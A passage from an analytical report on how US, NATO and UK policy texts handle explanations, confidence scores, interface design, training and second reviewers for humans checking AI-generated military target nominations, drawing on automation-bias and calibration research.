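None of the policy texts requires explanations that reviewers can check. Under the American directive, staff could explain a weapon's technology perfectly and still have no way to check the nomination on the screen. NATO's verification and validation mechanisms check the application, which can pass and still produce a wrong nomination.

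The British texts come closer, since the 2022 policy mentions auditing an output, which is a form of checking. However, the audit has to satisfy those who are formally accountable, which may not include the reviewer, and it could happen after a strike.

Paragraph 167 of JSP 936 is the only provision that recommends explanations of outputs, but it doesn't set a test for whether they help. The highlights on the beer reviews could have counted as appropriate explanations under it, even though they made people worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Other paragraphs recommend identifying alternative sources of information and having an expert check outputs that support risky decisions. These measures could help a reviewer find mistakes, but the paragraphs don't require explanations to make checking easier.

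Paragraph 61 may be the most useful provision for a team that wants to do better, because it requires the team to work out how much understanding each group needs. The team could decide that reviewers who accept or reject nominations need to be able to recognise a wrong one in the time they have, and choose only explanations that help them do so. But only the analysis is compulsory, and a team that relied on paragraph 60 could conclude that reviewers need to know how the system performed in tests but need no explanation of the nomination in front of them.

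## Requirements to report uncertainty, and what confidence scores do for reviewers

A confidence score takes much less time to read than an explanation. A reviewer with about a minute per nomination can take in a number or a colour at a glance. Of the American, NATO and British texts, only the British one recommends anything like a confidence score, and none requires one.

### What the texts say about uncertainty

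The word "confidence" appears six times in Directive 3000.09, each time in the phrase "sufficient confidence". The Department of Defense means the confidence that officials gain from testing, training and monitoring. For example, these measures should assure them sufficiently that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts to it. Officials could have that confidence in a detector that never shows its operator a confidence score.

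The directive comes closest to requiring a display of uncertainty where it says a weapon's interface must give "transparent feedback on system status". A warning that fog had put a detector outside its operating domain would probably count as system status. A confidence score for a single vehicle fits the phrase less well, because it describes one output rather than the system.

NATO's published summaries of its 2021 and 2024 AI strategies do not mention confidence scores or uncertainty in outputs. The nearest wording is the commitment to "appropriately understandable" applications. According to the 2024 summary, NATO expects a growing range of standards and assessment templates, and one of those could require confidence scores.

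In paragraph 167 of JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence recommends that models "should" provide "measures of uncertainty that are understandable to the various stakeholders", but does not require it. The ministry adds that different groups may need different views. For example, an engineer might get a probability to three decimal places, while an analyst gets a green or amber border.

Paragraph 6 of JSP 936 contains a firmer duty about a different kind of uncertainty. When uncertainty is considerable, for instance because the operating environment is changing fast, the people who own the risk "must" understand it and communicate the risks to everyone involved in operating the system. A British analyst should therefore be told if a detector has become less reliable in current conditions, but may not be told which individual nominations are doubtful.

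Paragraph 167 also doesn't require a measure of uncertainty to be accurate. "Understandable" means that the reader knows what the number means, and a reader can understand "95% certain" even if the system is right only 70% of the time.

### The stricter rules for human analysts

Intelligence agencies have far more detailed rules on how people express uncertainty. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies, sets them out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). An analyst who expresses a likelihood must choose from fixed terms, each tied to a range of probabilities.

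Britain has a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick. Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, developed the original in the early 2000s. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for analysts across government, now publishes an updated version. The table combines ODNI's ranges with those in PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

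| American term | Range | British term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
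| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to under 100% |

(ODNI also allows a second set of terms with the same ranges, such as "probable" for "likely", and discourages analysts from mixing the two.)

Software that used these scales to label its outputs would lose information. Scores of 0.80 and 0.94 are both "very likely" on the American scale, but if the scores are accurate, 1,000 nominations at 0.80 include 200 wrong ones and 1,000 at 0.94 include 60. The British scale has gaps between its ranges, so a score of 0.93 has no label.

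PHIA prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. That reason applies less to a detector, because it produces a number anyway and testers can check it against thousands of labelled images. It applies again when the detector is used in conditions nobody has tested, because the decimal places then mean very little.

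Both countries also ask analysts to distinguish likelihood, which is how probable it is that a statement is true, from confidence, which is how sound the basis for that judgement is. ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. PHIA has analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering the information they had, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex or changeable the subject is.

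A machine's "confidence score" corresponds to what analysts call likelihood, so reviewers can misread it. An analyst who sees "confidence: high" beside a box might reasonably think the sources are good, when it means only that the model gave its label a high probability. According to the National Intelligence University, agencies have also used the term inconsistently among themselves, and the American directive never defined confidence levels.

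The distinction would be useful on a targeting screen. Suppose an analyst writes that a building is very likely a naval headquarters, but that confidence in this judgement is low because the newest photograph is 13 years old. The low confidence gives the commander a reason to wait. A single score of 0.90 would not, because a model can match an old photograph to a label perfectly well. In the Minab school strike, the American intelligence was out of date, and a warning of low confidence was missing.

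### Whether those rules reach a machine's output

Neither country's analytic standards appear to apply directly to a machine's nomination. ODNI's directive covers the intelligence community's analytic products, refers throughout to the analyst's judgement and confidence, and does not mention AI. A box on a video feed is hard to describe as an analytic product, and an artillery unit's targeting cell is probably not part of the intelligence community as American law defines it.

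Under PHIA's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*, the British standards apply to members of the government's Intelligence Analysis Profession who do all-source assessment, which means combining different kinds of intelligence. In the standards, PHIA (2025) says analysts "should" use the yardstick and should explain any other wording they choose.

The rules can still apply indirectly when an intelligence agency vets a target and its analyst relies on a detector. The analyst has to express likelihood in the prescribed terms. ODNI also expects the analyst's product to describe the quality of its sources and methods, including the age of the information and possible deception by the other side. An analyst who took that seriously would want to know how often the detector is wrong. But the caveat comes from the analyst rather than the detector, and intelligence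 agencies don't vet every target.

Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, examined how the British standards might incorporate machine output. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals agency GCHQ commissioned the work. The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, mostly analysts and officials, then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials made decisions about election security using invented results from a machine-learning classifier.

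One proposal is for analysts to simplify the technical detail in stages. They start with measures such as error rates and the origin of the training data, summarise these as the model's accuracy and past consistency, and then combine those into one rating of "statistical confidence". That rating helps the analyst choose a term from the yardstick and write the separate statement of confidence. The analyst stays responsible for the result, and most decision-makers would need to know little more than that AI was involved.

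This suits a written assessment for ministers. It suits a stream of nominations less well, because accuracy and past consistency are properties of a model. If the rating depends on those alone, every nomination from the same model gets the same rating, and the reviewer still can't tell which ones to doubt. (The study deliberately left out operational and tactical decisions, so this is a limit on borrowing from it rather than a flaw.)

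In April 2024, Hughes and colleagues recommended that PHIA write guidance on expressing uncertainty in intelligence that draws on AI. The standards that PHIA published in March 2025 do not mention AI, though internal guidance may exist.

The officials in the exercise held the AI to a stricter standard than they usually apply to other sources. They wanted corroboration they could interpret for themselves, and they did not think the AI's output alone justified high-stakes action. They also knew researchers were watching and, unlike a reviewer with 72 seconds, had time to ask questions.

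### Calibration and discrimination

A useful confidence score needs two separate properties. The first is calibration, or agreement between the scores and how often the system is actually right. In symbols, a system is calibrated if

P(right | score = *s*) = *s*

for every score *s* that it gives. Of all the nominations scored 0.70, 70% should be right.

The other property is discrimination, which is how well the scores separate right nominations from wrong ones. A common measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right nomination has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the scores do no better than chance.

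The hypothetical system that nominates 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, might score 800 nominations at 0.95, of which 40 are wrong, and 200 at 0.70, of which 60 are wrong. Both scores are perfectly calibrated, since 760 of the 800 (95%) and 140 of the 200 (70%) are correct. The discrimination measure is about 0.72.

These scores would help a reviewer decide where to look. A careful check of the 200 low-scored nominations would cover 60 wrong ones, compared with about 20 in 200 picked at random. If the same 20 people spent the hour on 200 nominations, they would also have six minutes for each instead of 72 seconds.

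The drawback is that nobody looks at the other 800. Checking only the low-scored group can catch at most 60 of the 100 errors, however good the reviewers are, because the other 40 were scored at 0.95 and go through unchecked. The reviewers in the original example caught 30 errors by looking at everything quickly. To beat that, reviewers who look only at the low-scored group have to catch more than half of the errors in it. Six minutes might be enough if they have a fresh image, but might not be if they have only the same blurred one.

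Suppose another system makes the same nominations but scores every one of them at 0.90. It is also perfectly calibrated, because 900 of the 1,000 are right. But its discrimination is 0.5, so its scores don't help reviewers choose which nominations to check. A third system might score the same two groups at 0.99 and 0.97. It separates them as well as the original system does, but a reviewer who sees 0.97 is unlikely to guess that 30% of the nominations with that score are wrong.

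| Scores for the groups of 800 and 200 | Calibrated | Discrimination | What the reviewer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.70 | Yes | 0.72 | A guide to which nominations need checking, and how badly |
| 0.90 and 0.90 | Yes | 0.50 | The average error rate, and no guide |
| 0.99 and 0.97 | No | 0.72 | The right order, with false reassurance |

All three systems could satisfy paragraph 167 of JSP 936, because each gives an understandable measure of uncertainty. The system that scores everything at 0.90 would meet a requirement for calibration alone, and the system that scores everything close to 1 would meet a requirement for discrimination alone.

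Calibration matters most when someone sets a cut-off. A simple model of the choice is to approve a nomination when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *W*

where *p* is the chance that the nomination is right, *M* is the value of striking a genuine target and *W* is the harm of striking a wrong one. Rearranged, the rule is to approve when *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *W*/*M*. That ratio is 19 for a score of 0.95 and about 2.3 for a score of 0.70. A commander who thinks a wrong strike is ten times as bad as a missed target would therefore approve the 0.95 group and hold back the 0.70 group. But if nominations scored 0.95 are really right only 85% of the time, the true ratio is about 5.7, and the same commander is approving strikes that the commander's own rule would stop. (The law of war doesn't let commanders settle the matter by arithmetic alone.)

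A cut-off can also take effect before any reviewer is involved, in which case whoever sets it makes a large part of the reviewer's decision in advance. If developers set the software to display only nominations scored above 0.90, reviewers never see the 200 doubtful ones. The screen shows 40 wrong nominations instead of 100, but it also omits 140 genuine targets.

Finally, a confidence score applies only to the label the model assigns. Even a perfectly calibrated score of 0.95 for "launcher" or "building" is no evidence that the target is lawful, and explanations of the model's output have the same limit.

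### How calibration fails in the field

A system's calibration depends on the conditions in which it is used. Testers measure it on a particular set of images, and the result holds only as long as the images the system processes in service resemble that set.

A change in the mix of objects alone can make a detector poorly calibrated. Suppose developers test a detector on 500 launchers and 500 lorries, and it gives a launcher score of 0.90 to 225 of the launchers and 25 of the lorries. The score is well calibrated, because 90% of those 250 vehicles are launchers. A unit then uses the detector in a region where 1,000 vehicles include 100 launchers and 900 lorries. If the detector gives each kind of vehicle that score at the same rate as in testing, 45 launchers and 45 lorries receive it. Only half of the vehicles scored 0.90 are now launchers, although the model and the clarity of the images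 have not changed.

JSP 936 makes overstated confidence scores a little more likely. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that rare classes may need to be over-represented in a model's data so that the model classifies them properly. This is sensible for recognition, but a model trained on a much higher proportion of launchers than it will meet in use can overstate the chance that an object is a launcher, unless developers correct its scores for the real mix. In a war, that mix may be unknown and change from week to week. Such shifts affect the order of the scores much less than their values, so a reviewer could still use the order to decide what to check first.

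Using a system outside its operating domain can damage both properties. Many classifiers divide their probability among a fixed list of labels. If the list contains only launchers, lorries and towed guns, the classifier must still divide its probability among those three when it sees an irrigation machine. One label may get a high score because the machine looks even less like the other two. The score is a poor warning of this failure because it comes from the same model that has failed.

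Operating conditions can change even when a system stays in the same place. Hughes and colleagues cite research that found machine-learning models degraded over time in 91% of cases, as the data they processed in use came to differ more from their training data. They also describe a feedback loop in which a biased model influences what data people collect, the new data have the same bias, and the model then gives higher confidence scores to its predictions on those data.

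This could happen with Maven, whose developers learn from analysts' verdicts. If hurried analysts accept most of the wrong detections, and developers treat those verdicts as correct, later versions could learn to make the same mistakes with higher confidence scores. Whether this has happened is not publicly known.

Chaining models can also make a displayed score misleading. Suppose one model scores a vehicle as a launcher at 0.80, and a second model, whose score depends on the first being right, scores the launcher as belonging to a particular enemy unit at 0.95. The chance that both are right is 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%, but if the screen shows only the last score, the reviewer sees 95%.

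Deception does the most harm because an enemy can aim for high scores by giving decoys the features that a detector is built to recognize. Suppose the enemy adds 50 decoys to the 1,000 nominations in the example and the system scores all of them at 0.95. The high-scored group now holds 850 nominations, 90 of them wrong, so its accuracy falls from 95% to about 89%. Discrimination suffers more. A careful check of the low-scored group could previously catch up to 60% of all errors, but now it can catch at most 60 of 150, or 40%. A reviewer who relies on the scores to choose which nominations to check will miss the decoys.

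The British text, JSP 936, is stronger on unfamiliar inputs than on displaying uncertainty. It requires teams to demonstrate that an AI behaves safely when it receives inputs from outside its operating domain, and to monitor conditions so that it stays within that domain. Security analyses must consider adversaries who use misleading inputs to cause wrong outputs. A team could meet the first requirement by having the software withhold its confidence score or show "unfamiliar conditions" instead. JSP 936 does not require this, and it would work only if the software could recognise unfamiliar conditions, which tools mostly can't do yet.

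### Early experiments with pilots and soldiers

Researchers were testing confidence displays well before the current policies. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) starts from the problem that operators usually know only a system's overall reliability, which makes it hard to decide whether to follow its advice in a particular case.

In one study, 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator, using an automated aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw continually updated information about its confidence. Those who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work.

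This is good evidence, from experts at the task, that a changing score can improve decisions under pressure. But it only partly concerns the rejection of wrong advice, because a pilot who reverses a response has had feedback from the aircraft. A reviewer cannot reverse a strike after seeing what it hit.

Two later experiments came closer to battlefield conditions by using combat identification aids, which send a signal to a person or vehicle and look for a friendly reply. If there is no reply, the aid gives the answer "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend with broken equipment. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) had 24 participants do a simulated identification task with and without such an aid. They varied the aid's reliability and told half of the participants how reliable it was.

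Participants who knew the reliability adjusted to it more appropriately. The study measured this adjustment by response bias, a person's general readiness to treat a target as hostile. A reviewer who becomes more cautious rejects more correct nominations as well as more wrong ones. The study therefore shows that people can use a stated reliability to adjust their overall caution, but not that they got better at telling which answers were wrong.

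Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011), in *Beyond Identity*, tested ways to show the aid's reliability on the display itself. They compared a pie chart with a random mesh pattern, and displays that combined the target's identity and the aid's reliability with displays that separated them. People relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined the two. They were better at distinguishing the targets (higher sensitivity) with the mesh than with the pie chart. In a second experiment, which used brief views of still scenes, the mesh's advantage appeared only at the lower levels of reliability.

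Sensitivity is closer to what a targeting reviewer needs, because improving it can help the reviewer reject a larger share of wrong nominations without a matching rise in false rejections. But the comparison was between display formats, so it is stronger evidence for choosing a format carefully than for showing a score at all. A British team could follow paragraph 167 with either format, since both are understandable.

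### Why knowing when to doubt may not be enough

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked online participants to predict, with an AI's help, whether a person described in a short profile earned more than $50,000 a year. Some participants saw the AI's confidence score for each case. Those who did followed the AI more when its score was high than when it was low, but the scores did not make the joint decisions more accurate.

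The researchers' preferred explanation is that people knew too little themselves to correct the AI's errors. A low score prompted them to reconsider, but the cases that were hard for the AI were often hard for them too.

In a task with two possible answers, a calibrated system that recommends the likelier one is right at least half the time, so someone who knows only the confidence score will be most accurate by following every recommendation, including those at 0.55. The score can raise accuracy only when the person has other information to combine with it. Targeting differs because a wrong strike may be much worse than a missed target, so a reviewer can reasonably reject a nomination that is probably right. Rejecting nominations scored 0.70 would reduce wrong strikes, but it would also give up more than two genuine targets for every error caught.

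A low score is most useful when it leads the reviewer to get more evidence, such as a newer image or data from a second sensor. If the reviewer has nothing else to look at, using the score mostly trades one kind of error for the other and does little to reduce both. The explanation experiments by Bansal and colleagues can't show how much a score contributes, because every participant who had the AI's help also saw its score.

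### Scores that are wrong, and uncertainty in words

The experiments described so far gave people reasonably accurate information. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied misleading confidence scores in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy*. Miscalibrated scores made people rely on the AI less appropriately and make worse decisions, and people found the miscalibration hard to detect.

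In a second experiment, the researchers told participants how well calibrated the AI was. This helped them notice poor calibration, but they then trusted the badly calibrated AI too little and rejected too much of its good advice, so their decisions did not improve. A warning label on a detector with unreliable scores could well have the same effect, leading analysts to reject more correct nominations as well as more wrong ones. It seems better to fix or remove the scores than to add a warning.

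Language models can state doubt in a sentence as easily as in a number, which raises the question of how to word it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions and showed some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers opened with first-person doubt, as in the title, participants agreed with the system less often and got more questions right. An exploratory analysis suggested that they did better because they relied less on wrong answers, although some overreliance remained. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but...") had a weaker effect.

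This is some of the more direct evidence that a statement of uncertainty can help people reject wrong outputs. The participants were ordinary users answering medical questions. The experimenters chose which answers expressed uncertainty, whereas a real system would have to make that choice correctly on its own.

Language models do not convey their uncertainty well by default, according to *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025). The study compared a model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigns to its answers, with how likely people thought the answers were to be right. People who read the model's standard explanations overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

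When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates moved closer to the true rate, and people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both improvements matter for a confidence score. The study measured what people believed about the answers, not whether they rejected them, so it does not provide a rejection rate for wrong nominations. It does suggest that an analyst reading a conversational system's ranked list of targets could give tone and length too much weight unless someone ties the wording to a measured probability. The intelligence agencies' scales already include terms for doing this.

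Evidence from intelligence analysts is thin. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025), a report from an American national laboratory, describes efforts to build systems, based on large general-purpose models, that would report their uncertainty to analysts. It also examines what analysts would need in order to trust these systems to the right degree. In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) argue that people have to keep adjusting their trust when a system's performance fluctuates or its output conflicts with other sources. Both conditions are normal in a targeting cell.

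A score may also change how confident reviewers are in their own judgement. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), Li, Yang and colleagues found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's confidence, and that the effect could persist after the AI was removed. An analyst who doubted a nomination might doubt it less on seeing a score of 0.95, without having learned anything new about the vehicle. The effect was weaker when participants learned immediately whether each decision was right, but targeting reviewers seldom get such feedback.

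## Requirements on interfaces, training and independent checks

Other requirements concern the reviewer's working conditions rather than the model's output. They cover how designers lay out the screen, what training reviewers get, and whether anyone else checks the target. Some of these are firmer than the requirements for explanations and confidence scores. The British JSP 936, for example, makes a human-centred design process compulsory but only recommends explanations and measures of uncertainty.

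### The American interface clause and system status

The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons has an interface clause intended to let operators make "informed and appropriate decisions regarding the engagement of targets". Under this clause, the interface "will" be readily understandable to trained operators, provide "transparent feedback on system status" and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The neighbouring clause on explainable technology applies only to an "appropriate" degree, in line with the potential harm. The interface clause has no such qualifier, so a programme office has less room to argue that it need not comply.

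The clause requires only a modest level of understanding. The directive's example is an interface that clearly indicates which actions operators need to perform and which the system will perform. An operator can know which button approves a target without knowing whether the vehicle marked on the screen is a launcher.

The 2012 version of the directive called for "traceable" feedback on system status, and the 2023 version changed the word to "transparent". Neither version defines its term. "Traceable" might have suggested that operators could follow a warning back to its cause, while "transparent" suggests only that they can see the warning. The change probably makes little difference in practice.

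The directive's glossary defines an "operating state" as a variable or vector "reflecting the status of the system", which might cover the system's mode and whether its sensors and data link are working. A reviewer who knows only the system's status can judge a nomination only by the group it belongs to. In the earlier example, a reviewer warned about snow would know that the nomination on the screen has a 30% chance of being wrong, but not whether it is wrong.

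Status information is more useful when the software links it to the nomination. If a camera failed at 03:50 and a nomination appears at 04:12, a note that the nomination relies on an image from before the failure gives the reviewer a reason to look again. With only a light in the corner to show that the camera is offline, the reviewer has to work this out. Either display would arguably satisfy the clause.

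A system can also work perfectly while the target is wrong. Every feed and model could have been running normally before the strike on the school in Minab, because the error came from outdated intelligence.

The downing of Iran Air Flight 655 shows how much a system's layout can matter even when the system works. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending. The crew had only minutes to find the correct information and act on it. Fogarty attributed much of the error to stress and recommended changes that would let the ship's large displays show altitude.

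### The British design process

British policy regulates how teams design the screen more than how it must look. In paragraphs 118 to 122 of JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to use a recognised human-centred design approach throughout a system's life. They must identify the users, turn users' needs into requirements with acceptance criteria, and involve users in development and testing. They must do so again after software updates or retraining. This could matter a great deal for a detector that learns from analysts' verdicts, because each new version may fail in new places.

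(A footnote says that "users" include people who are "affected by the system". Read literally, that covers families living beside a target, though the drafters can hardly have meant to invite them to trials.)

For military equipment, teams must also follow the ministry's existing human-factors process. According to another footnote, this process, its accompanying standard and its technical guides "do not specifically address AI technologies", so a team could follow the compulsory steps and find little in them about overreliance.

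Paragraph 125 may be the most valuable part. It requires teams to analyse how they divide work between people and AI in every mode of operation, partly to keep people in control of the system's effects. There is some evidence that this division matters. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) gave 18 people a "sensor to shooter" task in which they chose targets to engage. One kind of automation organised the information, while others recommended decisions.

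Reliable automation made people faster, whether it organised information or recommended decisions. But when a mostly reliable system made a mistake, recommendations reduced accuracy more than organised information did. With a less reliable system, both reduced accuracy. The researchers advised designers who can't guarantee reliable recommendations to give users tools for inspecting the raw data. A targeting system designed on that advice might point out a vehicle that resembles a launcher and leave the analyst to decide whether to propose it as a target. The experiment was small, but its task was unusually close to the targeting decisions discussed here.

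### Training people to expect failures

The Department of Defense requires the armed services to certify that operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons have been trained to use appropriate judgment. The services must also review their training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the system's limitations under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. Like the interface clause, these requirements apply to weapons but probably not to separate targeting software.

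In paragraph 129 of JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence says training should help users "calibrate their trust", meaning that they rely on the system as much as its performance in the current conditions warrants. (This is different from calibrating a confidence score.) The ministry calls it "essential" for training to include edge cases, which are unusual situations near the limits of what the system can handle, and situations that force people to go back to working without the AI. JSP 936 defines only "must" and "should", so a team that skipped the edge cases could dispute whether it had broken a rule.

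Experiments partly support showing people an aid's failures during training. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who met occasional failures of the aid during training later checked significantly more of the information needed to verify its diagnoses. They still did not check everything, and the paper concluded that such training might not be enough to remove the risk. Checking too little was associated with following a wrong diagnosis.

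Training people about automation bias has also had mixed results. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) tested such training in a simulated flight task. Trained participants were less likely to follow a wrong instruction from the automation, but just as likely as others to miss a problem it had failed to report. The first result is the relevant one for a targeting reviewer, because a wrong nomination is something the machine has put forward.

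General knowledge of AI does not replace practice with a particular system's failures. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as their own side's or the enemy's. (Horowitz is the former official who presented the 2023 directive to the press.) Participants could change their initial answers after receiving advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst.

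People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were most prone to automation bias, which then levelled off among people who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and whether the researchers described the aid as thoroughly tested also affected how people responded to it.

The result counts against treating an hour of online AI awareness training as a safeguard, since a short introductory course might move soldiers from healthy suspicion to the point where they trust AI most. The study doesn't show that this happens, because it compared people with different existing backgrounds and did not train anyone. The participants were also members of the public, who had no reason to fear the consequences of a mistake.

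Several American bills of 2026 include training requirements. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), a review of the Senate proposals, found that they do not describe what effective training involves or how it should address overreliance. A bill by Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton would have the Pentagon study whether working with AI erodes people's own skills. Such erosion could make training about AI failures less effective, because an analyst who has forgotten how to read imagery can learn that the detector makes mistakes and still be unable to spot one.

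Failure training also has drawbacks. Checking more takes longer, and a course full of dramatic failures could lead analysts to reject good nominations as well as bad ones. The experiments provide no firm figure for these false rejections, so a force adopting such training would have to measure them itself.

### Making reviewers decide before they see the answer

None of the American, NATO or British texts requires a reviewer to pause or to form an independent view first, although a British team could adopt either measure through the design process. Researchers call these measures cognitive forcing because they make people think about a problem before accepting an answer.

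The best-known experiment is *To Trust or to Think* by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021). The researchers asked 199 online participants to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. These designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with simply showing a suggestion and an explanation, but did not eliminate it. People gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The designs also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't.

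A later study, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), makes the trade-off clearer. In it, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. When they had to record a provisional finding before seeing the AI's advice, they agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. In targeting, this would raise both the wrong-nomination rejection rate and the false rejection rate. Recording a finding first also made the radiologists less inclined to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Surprisingly, it did not make them slower.

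Deciding before hearing a machine's advice does little to protect people from deferring to it if they have nothing to check their answer against. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) simulated decisions about drone strikes in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw images briefly, decided whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and then heard a robot's opinion. The robot disagreed at random, but participants still reversed their identification in most of those cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

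Part of the difference may be due to the radiologists' expertise, and part may be because radiologists can look at the X-ray again, while Holbrook's participants had to rely on their memory of the images. If so, reviewers who are required to make a first decision also need to be able to look at the image again.

Maven also poses a practical obstacle, because it draws its box before the analyst sees the image. Hiding the box would waste much of the detector's value, since its main job is to find small objects in large amounts of imagery. A compromise would be to show the analyst the relevant part of the image without a label and ask what it contains. The analyst would know that the detector had flagged something, but not that it had applied the label "launcher".

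Pausing for 30 seconds on each of 1,000 nominations adds more than eight hours of labour. At the pace of the earlier example, a team of 20 that now finishes in an hour would need about 85 minutes. The team could pause only on nominations that are near homes or schools or have low confidence scores, but it would then miss any mistakes elsewhere.

### Second reviewers and expert checks

Paragraph 180 of the UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 states that a relevant expert "should" apply additional checks to the output when AI supports "important/risky decision-making". Approving a strike is surely a risky decision, so a British targeting team would need a good reason to skip these checks. The paragraph does not specify whether the expert has to work independently of the first reviewer, or whether the expert's objection stops the strike.

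In the hypothetical example, reviewers reject 30% of wrong nominations and 5% of correct ones. The table shows what would happen under different rules for combining the two verdicts if a second reviewer with the same ability judged each nomination independently.

| Rule | Wrong nominations rejected | Correct nominations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 5% |
| Two reviewers, either can reject | 51% | 9.75% |
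| Two reviewers, both must reject | 9% | 0.25% |

The first two-person rule stops 21 more wrong strikes but also blocks about 43 more correct nominations. It nearly doubles the work, because the second reviewer has to check the 925 nominations that the first approved. The rule that both must reject is worse than having no second reviewer, at least for people the machine wrongly nominated. A unit could adopt this rule by accident, for example by letting the second reviewer overrule the first one's rejections.

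In practice, two checkers are seldom independent. Two analysts looking at the same blurred image often make the same mistake, and each may also check less carefully because the other is there. In the flight experiment by Skitka and colleagues, two-person crews were as likely as individuals to follow wrong instructions from the automation. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) found that people checked an automated system less and detected fewer of its failures when a partner shared the job, and that the pairs' combined results were no better than those of people working alone.

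This could easily cancel the benefit. If having a partner lowered each reviewer's rejection rate from 30% to about 16%, the pair would catch 30% of wrong nominations, the same as one person who felt fully responsible.

Experts are also prone to automation bias. For *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced readers' accuracy fell from about 82% when the suggestion was correct to 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%. Experience helped, which supports the ministry's preference for an expert, but the experts also saw the suggestions before giving their own answers.

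In a useful expert check, the expert would therefore start without knowing the first reviewer's verdict or, where possible, the machine's, and would use different evidence. Paragraph 42 of JSP 936 recommends identifying alternative sources of information, which could provide that evidence, but the document doesn't connect this recommendation to the one on expert checks.

One of the American bills, by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, includes a similar idea. According to Just Security, it would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to people for additional review. This would save labour but miss mistakes that the system presents with high confidence.

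### Workload and time pressure

These measures all take time, and there is reasonable evidence from military participants that overloaded operators perform worse. *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007) tested 42 US Navy personnel on a simulation of redirecting missiles in flight to urgent new targets. Each person supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles. With 16, performance was significantly worse on three measures, and so was situational awareness. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance begins to suffer when operators are busy more than about 70% of the time.

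That threshold is a rough guide for other tasks, but it indicates how little slack a targeting cell may have. If a nomination arrives every 72 seconds and takes a minute to review, the reviewer is busy 83% of the time. To stay below 70%, the reviewer would have to finish each review in about 50 seconds, with no time for an expert check or a forced pause. Otherwise the unit would need more reviewers or fewer nominations.

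Time pressure can also change which kind of AI assistance works. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, gave people logic puzzles with different forms of AI assistance. Some forms became more useful relative to others under time pressure, and people who tended to over-rely on the AI used the assistance differently from those who didn't. A forced pause that works well in an unhurried laboratory test may therefore do little for an analyst who is short of time. Because the participants were solving puzzles, the study doesn't show which design would suit a targeting cell.

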